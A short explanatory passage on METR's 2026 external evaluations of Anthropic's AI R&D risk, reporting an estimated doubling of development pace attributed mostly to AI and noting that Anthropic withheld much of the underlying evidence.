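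Anthropic said in September that it planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. In November METR published two studies based on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The other study's central estimate is that AI development at Anthropic has reached roughly twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's contribution.

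Readers can't check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe in general terms what Anthropic had removed. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it.
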